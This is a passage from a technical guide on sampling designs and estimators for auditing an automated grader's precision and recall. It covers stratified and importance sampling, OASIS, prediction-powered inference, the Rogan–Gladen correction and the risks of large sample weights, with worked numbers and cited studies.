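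If each type needs its own estimate, its sample has to be almost as large as the sample for the whole pool. Estimating precision with a 5-point margin takes 246 accepted outputs for the whole pool and about 990 for five separate estimates. The total is less than five times 246 because each type has only 1,000 accepted outputs, and the audit would cover a substantial part of them. Estimating recall with the same margin takes about 4,120 labels without the flags and 1,730 with them, and separate estimates for five types take up to five times as many.

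When task types differ in size, the auditor must also choose how to divide the labels among them. Suppose 90% of accepted outputs are mathematics and 10% are science, precision is 80% in both, and the auditor has 100 labels for accepted outputs.

| Mathematics / science labels | Margin for mathematics | Margin for science | Margin for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 8.3 points | 24.8 points | 7.8 points |
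| 50 / 50 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 10.0 |

The equal split makes the estimate for science usable but widens the overall margin by about 2 points. The auditor should decide before sampling which task types need their own estimates, set a minimum number of labels for each, and allocate the remaining labels to reduce the overall margin. The overall figure must come from the weighted counts for the whole pool, not from averaging recall over strata. Recall is 100% among accepted outputs and 0% among rejected ones, so an average weighted by stratum size would equal the acceptance rate.

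## When does sampling by score beat sampling from fixed groups?

Stratified sampling gives every output in a group the same chance of being drawn, but a grader or second checker often gives each output its own score, such as a judge's confidence that the answer is correct. In importance sampling, the auditor uses these scores to set the probability qᵢ of drawing each output i, then makes n separate draws from the pool. The probabilities qᵢ form the proposal distribution.

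Each draw gets a Horvitz–Thompson weight of 1/(Nqᵢ), where N is the size of the pool. Estimated recall is the total weight of the correct accepted outputs drawn, divided by the total weight of all the correct outputs drawn. An output drawn twice counts twice but needs only one label.

### The best drawing probabilities

Most of the theory concerns the F-measure, which combines precision and recall:

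M = (number accepted and correct) / [α × (number accepted) + (1 − α) × (number correct)].

Setting α to 1 gives precision, 0 gives recall, and ½ gives the F1 score. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the proposal distribution that minimises the variance of the estimate in large samples. If c is the chance that a particular output is correct, the drawing probabilities are proportional to

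√[c(1 − M)² + α²(1 − c)M²] for accepted outputs,

(1 − α)M√c for rejected outputs.

For recall, these reduce to (1 − R)√c for accepted outputs and R√c for rejected ones. Drawing a correct accepted output raises estimated recall in proportion to 1 − R, drawing a correct rejected output lowers it in proportion to R, and an incorrect output has no effect. Write d for 1 − R or R, whichever applies, and C for the number of correct outputs in the pool. Then

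Var(R̂) ≈ (1/(nC²)) × Σ dᵢ²cᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the whole pool.

The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to dᵢ√cᵢ, by the same inequality that gives Neyman allocation. Because of the square root, an output that is 100 times as likely to be correct is only 10 times as likely to be selected. In the first pool, where recall is 67.8%, a rejected output is about twice as likely to be selected as an accepted output with the same c.

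To estimate precision, an auditor samples only accepted outputs, each with probability proportional to √[(1 − 2P)c + P²], where P is the precision and c is the probability that the output is right. At a precision of 80%, an output that is almost certainly wrong is four times as likely to be selected as one that is almost certainly right, because a wrong acceptance counts as 0, which is 0.8 away from the average of 0.8, while a right one counts as 1, which is only 0.2 away.

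A proposal designed for precision therefore cannot estimate recall. A proposal designed for the F1 score is a compromise between the two. If it used only the grader's verdict, it would draw about 91 of 400 outputs from the accepted group, close to the split of 100 accepted and 300 rejected recommended earlier for estimating both rates.

*Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (Sawade, 2013) gives the general proof and extends it to outputs that take different amounts of time to check. The auditor divides each drawing probability by the square root of the checking time, as in Neyman allocation when checking times differ. Sawade also shows that minimising the variance is enough in a large audit, because the squared bias of the estimate shrinks with 1/n² and the variance only with 1/n. An audit that finds only a handful of correct rejections may be too small for this to hold.

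### Why random draws take more accepted outputs

Suppose the auditor has no scores and uses the average rate in each group, with c at 0.80 for accepted outputs and 0.02 for rejected ones. The rule for recall gives

accepted: 5,000 × 0.322 × √0.80 ≈ 1,440,

rejected: 95,000 × 0.678 × √0.02 ≈ 9,110.

The accepted group gets 13.7% of the draws, or about 55 out of 400. With fixed strata, the best number was 27.

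The difference arises because importance sampling leaves the number of draws from each group to chance. If every accepted output were correct, a fixed stratum of accepted outputs would add no error to the estimate, however few were labeled. With random draws, the number of accepted outputs would still vary between audits, and so would the estimated number of correct acceptances. The error from a fixed stratum therefore depends on the variance of correctness, c(1 − c), while the error from random draws depends on its mean square, c. The square roots of these are 0.40 and 0.89 for the accepted group, and 0.140 and 0.141 for the rejected group, so importance sampling gives the accepted group a larger share of the draws.

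The random draws also give a wider margin for recall, 17.5 points instead of 16.0. The auditor can reduce it to 16.4 by weighting the accepted and rejected draws to their known group sizes afterwards. But when the verdict is the only information, fixed strata are simpler and slightly better.

### What a finer score adds

Scores become useful when outputs in the same stratum differ in their chance of being correct. In the earlier example, a second checker flagged 5,000 rejected outputs as possibly correct and left 90,000 unflagged. Suppose it also reports how confident it is:

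| Checker's opinion of a rejected output | Outputs | Correct | Chance of being correct | Relative chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably correct (flagged) | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 26.8 |
| Possibly correct (flagged) | 4,000 | 600 | 15% | 11.0 |
| Unlikely | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 4.9 |
| Very unlikely | 80,000 | 100 | 0.125% | 1 |

The next table compares four ways to use 400 labels. The last column shows the margin if the checker's scores are useless and every rejected output has the same 2% chance of being correct.

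| Design | Margin for recall if the scores are right | Margin if the scores are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted, 300 rejected at random | 17.4 points | 17.4 points |
| 100 accepted, 300 from two rejected strata (flagged and unflagged) | 11.0 | 19.5 |
| All 400 drawn by score | 10.3 | 23.8 |
| 100 accepted, 300 from four rejected strata | 8.4 | 22.1 |

Sampling by score does better than two strata, but worse than four strata that match the four levels exactly. A real score may take hundreds of different values, though, and an auditor's 300 labels for rejected outputs are too few to divide among hundreds of strata. Sampling by score keeps the differences that would be lost by grouping scores into a few wide bands, and it doesn't require the auditor to choose cut-offs.

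The advantage depends on the quality of the scores. Sawade points out that a poor proposal still leads to the right answer eventually, as long as every output that could affect the result has some chance of selection. But a poor proposal requires more labels. With useless scores, the third design in the table would need nearly twice as many as the first to reach the same margin.

The score must also describe the chance that the output is correct, not confidence in the verdict. If a judge rejects an output with 90% confidence, c should be 0.1. Even then, the number may be misleading. Sawade and colleagues' method substitutes the model's own scores for c. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) object that this assumes the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the items with a score of 0.6 are positive. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated, especially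 for rare categories.

### OASIS: correcting the scores during the audit

One remedy is to use the labels to correct the scores as they come in. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, developed an algorithm that does this for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In an audit of a grader, correct outputs take the place of true matches and accepted outputs take the place of predicted matches. OASIS works as follows:

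1. It sorts the pool into strata by score, using the cumulative square-root rule. Between 30 and 60 strata worked well on most of the datasets.
2. It takes the average score in each stratum as a first guess at the share of correct outputs there, and treats the guess as if it came from a chosen number of earlier labels.
3. It puts these shares and the current estimate of the F-measure into the formula of Sawade and colleagues, which gives each stratum a drawing probability.
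4. It mixes these probabilities with a small uniform component, so that every stratum keeps some chance of selection.
5. It draws a stratum, then an output at random within it, and asks a person for the label. The weight is the stratum's share of the pool divided by the probability of drawing that stratum.
6. It updates the stratum's estimated share and the F-measure, then returns to the third step.

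For example, if the first guess for a stratum is 30% and counts as ten labels, the algorithm starts with counts of three correct and seven incorrect. A new label of "correct" raises the estimate to 4/11, or 36%, and makes the next draw slightly more likely to come from that stratum.

The strata here let the algorithm apply what it learns from one output to others with similar scores, whereas the strata in earlier sections fix how many labels each group gets.

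Without the uniform component, the formula would give no draws to a stratum of only rejected outputs if its estimated share of correct ones were zero, so no later label could correct that share if it were wrong. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that with the uniform component, the estimate converges to the true value. The component also limits how large any weight can become, which matters because a few extreme weights can dominate an estimate.

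Their experiments used a uniform component of only 0.1%. In an audit of 400 labels, that would give an average of 0.4 uniform draws, far too few to reveal a bad score. A small audit should use 10% instead, which would give about 40 uniform draws and increase the variance by at most 11%, because every output would keep at least 90% of its ideal drawing probability.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested OASIS on samples from five entity-resolution datasets and one dataset of tweets, repeating each method 1,000 times:

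| Dataset | Items in the test pool | Negatives per positive | Precision | Recall | Result for OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-GoogleProducts | 676,267 | 3,381 | 59.7% | 18.5% | Best |
| restaurant | 149,747 | 3,328 | 90.9% | 88.8% | Best |
| DBLP-ACM | 53,946 | 2,697 | 100% | 90.0% | Best |
| Abt-Buy | 53,753 | 1,075 | 91.6% | 44.0% | Best |
| cora | 328,291 | 48 | 84.1% | 83.7% | Similar to the best |
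| tweets100k | 20,000 | 1 | 76.2% | 77.8% | No real difference |

The largest saving was 83% of the labels, on a dataset with more than 3,000 non-matches for every match. Proportional stratified sampling did little better than uniform sampling. Importance sampling with fixed probabilities did much better than either on the imbalanced datasets, but uncalibrated scores hurt it more than they hurt OASIS.

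Someone auditing a grader should expect a smaller saving. The first pool has 16 incorrect outputs for every correct one. Its rejected group has 49, which is about the same imbalance as in cora, where the choice of method mattered little. The algorithm also learns slowly. In one run on Abt-Buy, the estimated shares took about 4,000 labels to settle, and the drawing probabilities took about 8,500. The F-measure estimate can be accurate well before that, but an audit of 400 labels will depend heavily on the original scores.

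### Updating in batches

OASIS updates its sampling probabilities after every label, which is awkward when several people are labelling at once. Poms and colleagues instead label in batches, starting with 10 labels and doubling the size each time, so five batches make 310 labels. After each batch, they fit a curve that converts scores into chances of being correct, requiring only that a higher score never gives a lower chance. They then choose the next batch using the formula of Sawade and colleagues. On image categories that made up at most 0.1% of the data, their method needed up to 10 times fewer labels than competing methods. With 100 labels, the variance of its F1 estimate was 0.005, or a typical error of 7 points.

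Part of that efficiency comes from a shortcut that an audit of recall should avoid. Poms and colleagues draw only from the highest-scoring items and widen the range with each batch. In the first pool, the first batch would come from the top 30,000 outputs, and the other 70,000 could not be selected. They accept a slight bias in return for much lower variance, but the bias comes from missing false negatives, which an audit of recall needs to count.

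*Needle in a Haystack*, by Marchant and Rubinstein, generalizes OASIS into a framework that also works in batches. It can target any measure or set of measures that is a smooth function of averages over the pool, including accuracy or a whole precision-recall curve. Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is also such a function, so an auditor of a training verifier could target it directly.

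The framework also provides confidence intervals. Labels from an adaptive audit are not independent, because each label affects which outputs are sampled next, so the usual proof that the error is approximately normal does not apply. Marchant and Rubinstein prove a version that allows for this dependence. They also replace the separate strata of OASIS with a tree, in which a label from one stratum also updates the estimates for neighbouring strata.

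They compared the new method with OASIS and three simpler methods on seven datasets. After 2,000 labels, it had or tied for the lowest error in estimating the F1 score on every dataset except DBLP-ACM. When the original scores were accurate, importance sampling with fixed probabilities did about as well as either adaptive method. Adapting the probabilities is therefore most useful when an auditor has reason to distrust the scores and enough labels to correct them.

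Some graders provide no score. *Active Evaluation of Classifiers on Large Datasets*, by Katariya, Iyer and Sarawagi, presents a method for such cases, including classifiers made of hand-written rules. The method learns from the labels which features of an item go with correct decisions, and redraws the strata as more labels arrive. Its accuracy estimates had 15% to 62% less error than those of existing approaches. An auditor of a rule-based grader could use the method with features such as answer length and format, but would need a set of labelled examples to start.

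### Fixed strata with draws by score

An auditor can also fix the number of labels in each stratum and use scores to choose outputs within it. In the example with four confidence levels, drawing all 400 outputs by score gives a margin of 10.3 points for recall. Taking 100 accepted outputs at random and drawing 300 rejected outputs by score reduces the margin to 9.1 points. Fixing the numbers removes the chance variation that adds error for accepted outputs, and drawing by score concentrates the remaining labels on the most informative rejections.

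Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, studied this combination for estimating a classifier's error rate. They give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and within it they make the drawing probability proportional to a power of the score. Two theorems describe when the combination helps:

- It beats score-based draws alone if the variation between strata that it removes outweighs any loss from giving each stratum a share of the labels that matches its size. A good score might have sent more labels to the strata with the most errors.
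- It beats random draws from the same strata if the scores reduce the variance within strata on average. They can increase it in some strata, provided that they reduce it enough in others.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro call these conditions mild, but both depend on where the errors are, so an auditor can't check them before labelling.

They tested the combination on six datasets. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to uniform sampling. A value of 9 means a uniform sample would need about nine times as many labels for the same accuracy.

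| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| MNIST | 0.99% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
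| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary industrial data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary industrial data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The ninefold gain on MNIST comes almost entirely from the scores, since strata alone gave no improvement. The difference between 7.84 and 8.97 is also small compared with its uncertainty. The breast cancer results are better evidence for the combination, because scores alone did slightly worse than uniform sampling, while scores and strata together did better than it.

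Using scores alone did better than the combination in three rows. Two of these, CIFAR-10 with 750 labels and the proprietary data with 2,500, are effectively ties, because the differences are well within the standard errors. In the third, Digits with 80 labels, the combination was clearly worse.

The comparison somewhat favors all the score-based designs because the table shows representative settings from a larger set of trials, with different powers of the score for different datasets. An auditor would have to choose the power without seeing the results. The study measures overall error rates, so its proportional allocation is not a recommendation for estimating recall and precision. In the first pool, proportional allocation would provide only 20 accepted outputs. With the four-level scores, the margin for recall would be 9.2 points, as good as with 100 accepted outputs, but the margin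 for precision would rise back to 17.5 points.

Adaptive importance sampling did even better on MNIST, with an efficiency of 10.31 at 100 labels and 12.82 at 1,400. On the breast cancer data, it reached 1.22 at 50 labels, compared with 1.65 for the combination.

### Choosing a design

If the auditor has only the verdict, or a few categories such as flagged and unflagged, fixed strata are the best choice. They give narrower margins of error than random draws that use the same information, and the auditor knows in advance how many accepted and rejected outputs the sample will contain.

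An auditor who has a detailed score for rejected outputs should still fix the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs to label, then draw the rejected ones by score. If nobody has tested the score on similar outputs, a large uniform component limits the harm from a bad score and widens the margin only slightly if the score is good. In the four-level example, giving uniform sampling half the drawing probability within the rejected group produces a margin of 10.1 points if the scores are right and 19.3 if they are useless. Without the uniform component, the margins are 9.1 and 23.6. The mixture gives slightly smaller margins than the two-stratum design in both cases.

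The auditor has less reason to draw accepted outputs by score, because their margin is already small. Doing so may be worthwhile when precision is very high and the auditor wants to find rare wrong acceptances, as in the late-training pool. The false-positive rate uses the same formulas as recall, with incorrect outputs in place of correct ones.

Many auditors send all their outputs to labellers in one batch, which rules out adaptive methods. They can still calibrate the scores with labels from an earlier audit of the same grader, if the pool hasn't changed much. When labels can come back in stages, two or three batches are enough to notice that a score is badly wrong and make the drawing probabilities more even before choosing the remaining outputs to label. Updating after every label makes sense mainly for audits with thousands of labels and very rare correct outputs, where OASIS saved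 the most labels.

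## Can a second model reduce the number of human labels needed?

So far, the auditor has used the second model only to decide which outputs people should label. Its verdicts can also go into the estimate itself, because the auditor can cheaply collect one for every output in the pool. Human labels from a sample then correct the estimate for the second model's mistakes.

### The difference estimator

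Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the 95,000 rejected outputs in the first pool are correct. Let xᵢ be the second model's opinion of output i, which is 1 or 0 for a verdict and something in between for a score. Let yᵢ be 1 if the output is really correct and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The difference estimator is

T̂ = b × (sum of xᵢ over all rejected outputs) + (sum of (yᵢ − bxᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled ones).

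The weight b sets how much the second model counts. If b is 0, the formula becomes the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Take the lenient checker from the earlier example, which flags 5,000 rejected outputs as possibly correct. Of these, 1,500 really are correct, and so are 400 of the unflagged outputs. The auditor labels 300 rejected outputs at random, so each label represents about 317 outputs. By chance the sample contains 20 flagged outputs instead of the expected 16, and 7 correct outputs instead of 6. The labels alone give an estimate of 2,217. With b = 0.3, the estimate is

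0.3 × 5,000 + 316.7 × (7 − 0.3 × 20) ≈ 1,817,

which is closer to the true number, 1,900. The correction lowers the estimate because the sample has too many flagged outputs, and flagged outputs are more often correct.

The estimator is unbiased however poor the second model is. Averaged over all possible samples, the sum of bxᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled outputs equals b times the second model's total over the whole group, so the two terms containing xᵢ cancel on average and leave the true total of yᵢ. If the checker had flagged 5,000 outputs at random, the estimate would still average 1,900, although with b = 0.3 its variance would be 23% higher than with human labels alone. This argument requires the auditor to choose b without using the new labels, because fitting b to the same labels can add a little bias and some noise.

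The best weight is the slope of a regression of y on x. For a yes-or-no flag, this is the share of correct outputs among the flagged minus the share among the unflagged, or about 0.3 here. A weight of 1 would double the variance compared with human labels alone, because it treats every flagged output as correct when 70% are incorrect. In the sample above, a weight of 1 would give an estimate of 883.

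### What determines the saving

With the best weight, and a group much larger than the sample, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the second model's opinions and the gold labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for a model with yes-or-no verdicts:

ρ² = (t − u)² × F(1 − F) / (h(1 − h)),

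where t and u are the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that the model flags, h is the share it flags overall, and F is the share that is correct. The lenient checker flags 79% of the correct rejections and only 3.8% of the incorrect ones, but ρ² is just 0.22. The 300 labels are then worth about 386. If half the rejected outputs were correct, the same t and u would give a ρ² of 0.58. A second model saves fewer labels when correct outputs are rare, because even a low error rate on the incorrect outputs produces more wrong flags than right ones.

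Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to calculate how many outputs people need to review. If n\* human labels would be enough without a second model, the number n needed with one satisfies

N/n\* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²),

where N is the number of outputs the second model has judged. Having it judge more outputs helps less and less, and n never falls below n\*(1 − ρ²). To match 200 human labels when ρ² is 0.7, people have to review 65 outputs out of 2,000, and at least 60 however large the pool is. With the lenient checker, 234 labels would do the work of 300. Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates ρ² leads to an audit with too few labels.

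### Correcting within strata

If the auditor samples from several strata, they apply the estimator to each one separately, and only the correlation within each stratum matters. When a yes-or-no flag defines the strata, every output in a stratum has the same flag, so the flag can't reduce the variance within it any further. Proportional sampling of flagged and unflagged outputs reduces variance by the same 22% as using the best weight in a random sample, because both use the same information.

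A finer score can still help. In the earlier example, the checker also reported four levels of confidence, two for flagged outputs and two for unflagged ones. Flagged outputs had a 90% or 15% chance of being correct, depending on the level, and unflagged outputs had a 3% or 0.125% chance. Using these chances as xᵢ, with a weight of 1, reduces the variance by 43% within the flagged stratum but by 2% within the unflagged one. The table gives the margin for recall with 100 accepted and 300 rejected labels.

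| Use of the checker for rejected outputs | Margin for recall |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 points |
| Random sample, corrected with the four-level score | 12.8 |
| Two strata (83 flagged, 217 unflagged), no correction | 11.0 |
| Two strata, corrected with the four-level score | 10.3 |

Correction alone narrows the margin by 4.6 points and stratification alone by 6.4, but the two together narrow it by only 7.1.

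The estimator also works when each output has its own inclusion probability, but the best probability for a rejected output with a chance c of being correct is now proportional to √(c(1 − c)), the typical size of the error in the score, instead of √c. An output with a 90% chance of being correct is then 8.5 times as likely to be selected as one with a 0.125% chance, instead of 27 times. The second model's total already counts the first output as 0.9 of a correct output, so labeling it usually changes the estimate little. With 300 rejected outputs drawn this way, the margin for recall is 8.4 points, compared with 9.1 for drawing by score without a correction.

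### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The basic version estimates an average, such as the share of correct outputs, by adding the average human correction to the second model's average prediction, with the model's predictions given a weight of 1. PPI++, a refinement, estimates the best weight from the data. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that the basic version can have a higher variance than human labels alone, while PPI++ does at least as well as human labels alone in large samples.

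The paper's stratified method gives each stratum its own weight and applies Neyman allocation to y − bx instead of y, so more labels go where the second model's errors vary most. In simulations where the second model was equally good in both strata, the method did no better than ordinary PPI++. When the model's bias differed between the strata, ordinary PPI++ barely improved on human labels alone, while the stratified method gave much narrower intervals.

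Fisch and colleagues also tested the method on 2,727 machine-written summaries, to estimate how often the source document fully supported the summary. With ten strata based on the second model's score, 300 human labels gave about the same precision as 600 without the second model. But the 600 labels came from an unstratified sample, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reduction came from stratification and how much from the correction.

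An auditor can apply these methods with GLIDE, an open-source Python library that Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) describe in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. It has five ways of drawing the sample:

- uniformly
- from strata
- in whole clusters
- with probabilities based on the second model's uncertainty
- with probabilities that also take account of the cost of each label

GLIDE's ten estimators cover these designs and the use of several second models at once. Five use a normal approximation, which needs about 50 labels per stratum, and the other five use a bootstrap for smaller samples. GLIDE estimates averages, so an auditor who wants recall has to estimate the numbers of correct accepted and correct rejected outputs separately and combine them. Its Neyman option needs care because it uses the spread of the second model's predictions in place of the spread of the gold labels.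 If yes-or-no predictions define the strata, the spread of those predictions is zero in every stratum.

Merad and colleagues tested the library on 568 conversations that experts had marked as safe or risky. The second model marked 65.5% of them as risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts, and its correlation with the experts was 0.59. When 100 expert labels were used to correct the model's results, the intervals were as narrow as those from 143 to 157 expert labels without the model. Stratifying by application area did slightly better than sampling by the model's stated uncertainty. In simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time at every correlation tested from 0.1 to 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels with the second model gave about the same precision as 1,100 without it, but at 0.1 the model hardly reduced the number of labels needed.

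### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

In October 2026, Liu, Zou and colleagues measured in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* how much it helps to correct an estimate with automatic scores when the sampling already uses those scores. They used three datasets of human preferences between model responses, and human checks of whether evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. Every output already had a human judgement, so they could simulate audits that labelled a quarter of each pool and compare the estimates with the values from the full pool. Their reference method divided the outputs into ten bands by score, sampled each band in proportion to its size, and used no correction.

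On the preference datasets, ignoring the scores gave an average squared error 7% to 62% higher than the reference method. Adding a correction to the reference method reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% across all the datasets, even with the best possible fixed weights, calculated from the complete human judgements. Auditors have to estimate the weights, and when Liu and colleagues fitted a separate weight in each band on the preference datasets, the error rose by 3% to 9%. The same kind of correction reduced the error by 5% to 38% when there were no score bands.

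Changing the number of labels in each band had larger effects. When Liu and colleagues allocated labels using the second model's own uncertainty, the effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the model was almost certain that evidence supported the answers in the top band, so the rule cut that band's labels from 25 to five, but people found that evidence supported only 77% of those answers. When the researchers instead learned the allocation from a pilot and pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time for the 19 question-answering systems.

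A method can look much better than it is, depending on what it is compared with. One published method for choosing individual outputs to label beat its own uniform-sampling version for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple score bands for only four. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with score bands and proportional sampling, and adding anything else only if earlier labelled data show a benefit. For recall, though, sampling the flagged rejections at a higher rate is still better.

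Kim's calculations also show a modest gain from using different review rates in different strata. With a ρ² of 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, reviewing the second at a higher rate saved up to 12.9% compared with a single review rate. With ρ² values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. These figures assume that the gold labels vary equally in both strata, but in the first pool their variance differs greatly between flagged and unflagged rejections.

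### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Lee and colleagues correct a judge's score in a different way, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. If p is the share of outputs the judge accepts, R its recall and f its false-positive rate, then

share correct = (p − f) / (R − f).

For the first pool, with the grader as the judge, this gives (0.05 − 0.0106)/0.667, or 5.9%. If R and f are already known, the auditor can apply the formula to a new pool without new labels. If the labels come from the current pool and the auditor has weighted them by verdict to the known group sizes, the formula gives exactly the same share correct as the weighted labels alone.

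The denominator is Youden's index, which is small when the judge is weak, so errors in R and f then have a larger effect. They also matter more when correct outputs are rare. Applied to the lenient checker's flags, the formula gives the right answer of 1,900 correct rejections if the checker's false-positive rate is 3.76%. If an earlier test had put that rate at 3.0%, the answer would be about 2,830, and at 4.5% it would be about 970.

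Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats a plain random sample with the same number of human labels. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs must get at least 85.4% of each right, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are correct. If only 2% are correct, as among the rejected outputs, the minimum rises to about 98.1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

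The correction has a clearer advantage when the labelled outputs come from outside the pool. Lee and colleagues compared what each method assumes in that case. The last column of the table shows what would happen if an auditor used the grader as the judge and applied labels from the first pool to the late-training pool, where 95.6% of outputs are correct.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimated share correct |
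|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Share of outputs that are correct | 5.9% |
| Difference estimator (PPI with a weight of 1) | Average difference between gold label and verdict | 95.9% |
| Reusing precision and the false omission rate | Both of those rates | 76.1% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and the false-positive rate | 141% |

The difference estimator comes close only by luck, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel in both pools. Rogan–Gladen gives an impossible answer mainly because the grader's recall is 68% in the first pool but 97% in the late pool. A random sample from the current pool, weighted by its inclusion probabilities, requires none of these assumptions.

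In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the share of correct outputs differed between the two sets but the judge's error rates did not, and Rogan–Gladen was the only method they compared that remained unbiased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether error rates stay the same from one model's answers to another's. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But when error rates were measured on Qwen's answers, Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma was less accurate than Qwen, by 33 points with one judge and 22 points with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The first judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

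PPI++ with labels for both models put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, but most of its intervals missed the true difference. PPI++ is less sensitive to a weak judge because the weight it gives the judge's labels shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. Fiedler proves that this protection disappears if the auditor reuses one model's human labels for another. In that case, if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the estimate is unbiased only when the weight is 1 divided by Youden's index, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

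Shen and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates and the share of correct outputs together, while keeping the error rates within a range suggested by the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces variance. In their tests, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other unstratified methods, and a stratified version reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. Their theory covers only error rates fixed in advance, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so an auditor should test the method on fully labelled data before relying on it.

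### When the second model shares the grader's blind spots

A second model can correlate well with the gold labels across the whole pool without helping to find the grader's mistakes. For example, if a second model always agreed with the grader, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the gold labels in the first pool would be 0.52, and Kim's formula would suggest that it could halve the number of human labels. But the model would give every rejected output the same verdict, so its verdicts would have no correlation with correctness among the rejections. The same is true among the accepted outputs, so an audit that already samples by the grader's verdict would need just as many human labels.

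Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose the second model still flags 5,000 rejected outputs, but only 500 of them are correct because it makes errors on the same answer formats as the grader. The other 1,400 correct outputs that the grader rejected remain unflagged. With the best weight, ρ² falls from 0.22 to 0.02, and 300 human labels give the precision of about 306 labels used alone. The estimate is still right on average with either the best weight or a weight of 1, because the random sample includes outputs that both models wrongly reject. However, a weight of 1 would make the variance about three times as high as with human labels alone.

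An auditor should therefore measure the second model's correlation with the gold labels separately among accepted and rejected outputs, using an earlier audit if there is one. A random sample of 300 rejected outputs from the first pool contains only about six correct ones, too few to measure the correlation well. If no earlier labels exist, it is safer to plan for as many human labels as the audit would need without the second model.

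## What can make a weighted audit wrong?

Random selection and correct weights make an audit's estimates right on average, apart from a small bias in ratios. Rare finds with very large weights and multiple labelled outputs from the same prompt leave the estimate right on average, but can make it much less certain than its margin of error suggests. Wrong gold labels, outputs missing from the pool and decisions made after seeing the labels are more serious because they bias the estimate, and a larger sample narrows the margin of error without removing that bias.

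### Rare finds with large weights

In the design with a lenient second checker, the auditor labels 100 accepted outputs, 83 flagged rejections and 217 of the 90,000 unflagged ones. Each unflagged label represents about 415 outputs, and the auditor should expect to find one correct output among the 217. True recall is 67.8%. The table shows how estimated recall changes with the number of correct outputs found among the 217, when the other two groups match their averages.

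| Correct outputs found among the 217 | Chance | Estimated recall | Calculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 72.7% | 6.8 points |
| 1 | 37% | 67.6% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 63.2% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 59.3% | 13.3 |

A single label moves the estimate by four or five points. It also changes the margin of error, because the usual formula estimates the variance of the unflagged stratum from the same few finds. That stratum adds about 165,000 to the variance of the estimated number of correct rejections, but the formula estimates this contribution as zero when the auditor finds none and 509,000 when the auditor finds three. The audits that overstate recall the most therefore have the narrowest margins. With no finds, the interval runs from 66% to 80% and barely includes the true value. If the auditor also found 22 correct flagged outputs instead of 25, the interval would exclude the true value.

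A common check for extreme weights is Kish's effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 264 for these 400 labels, which looks adequate even though recall depends heavily on one expected find. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) noticed the same weakness in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks a given rule, drawing items with probabilities based on views and a risk score. When they made the risk score much less accurate in a simulation, the interval widened by 63% but the effective sample size hardly changed. They therefore also track the number of violations found.

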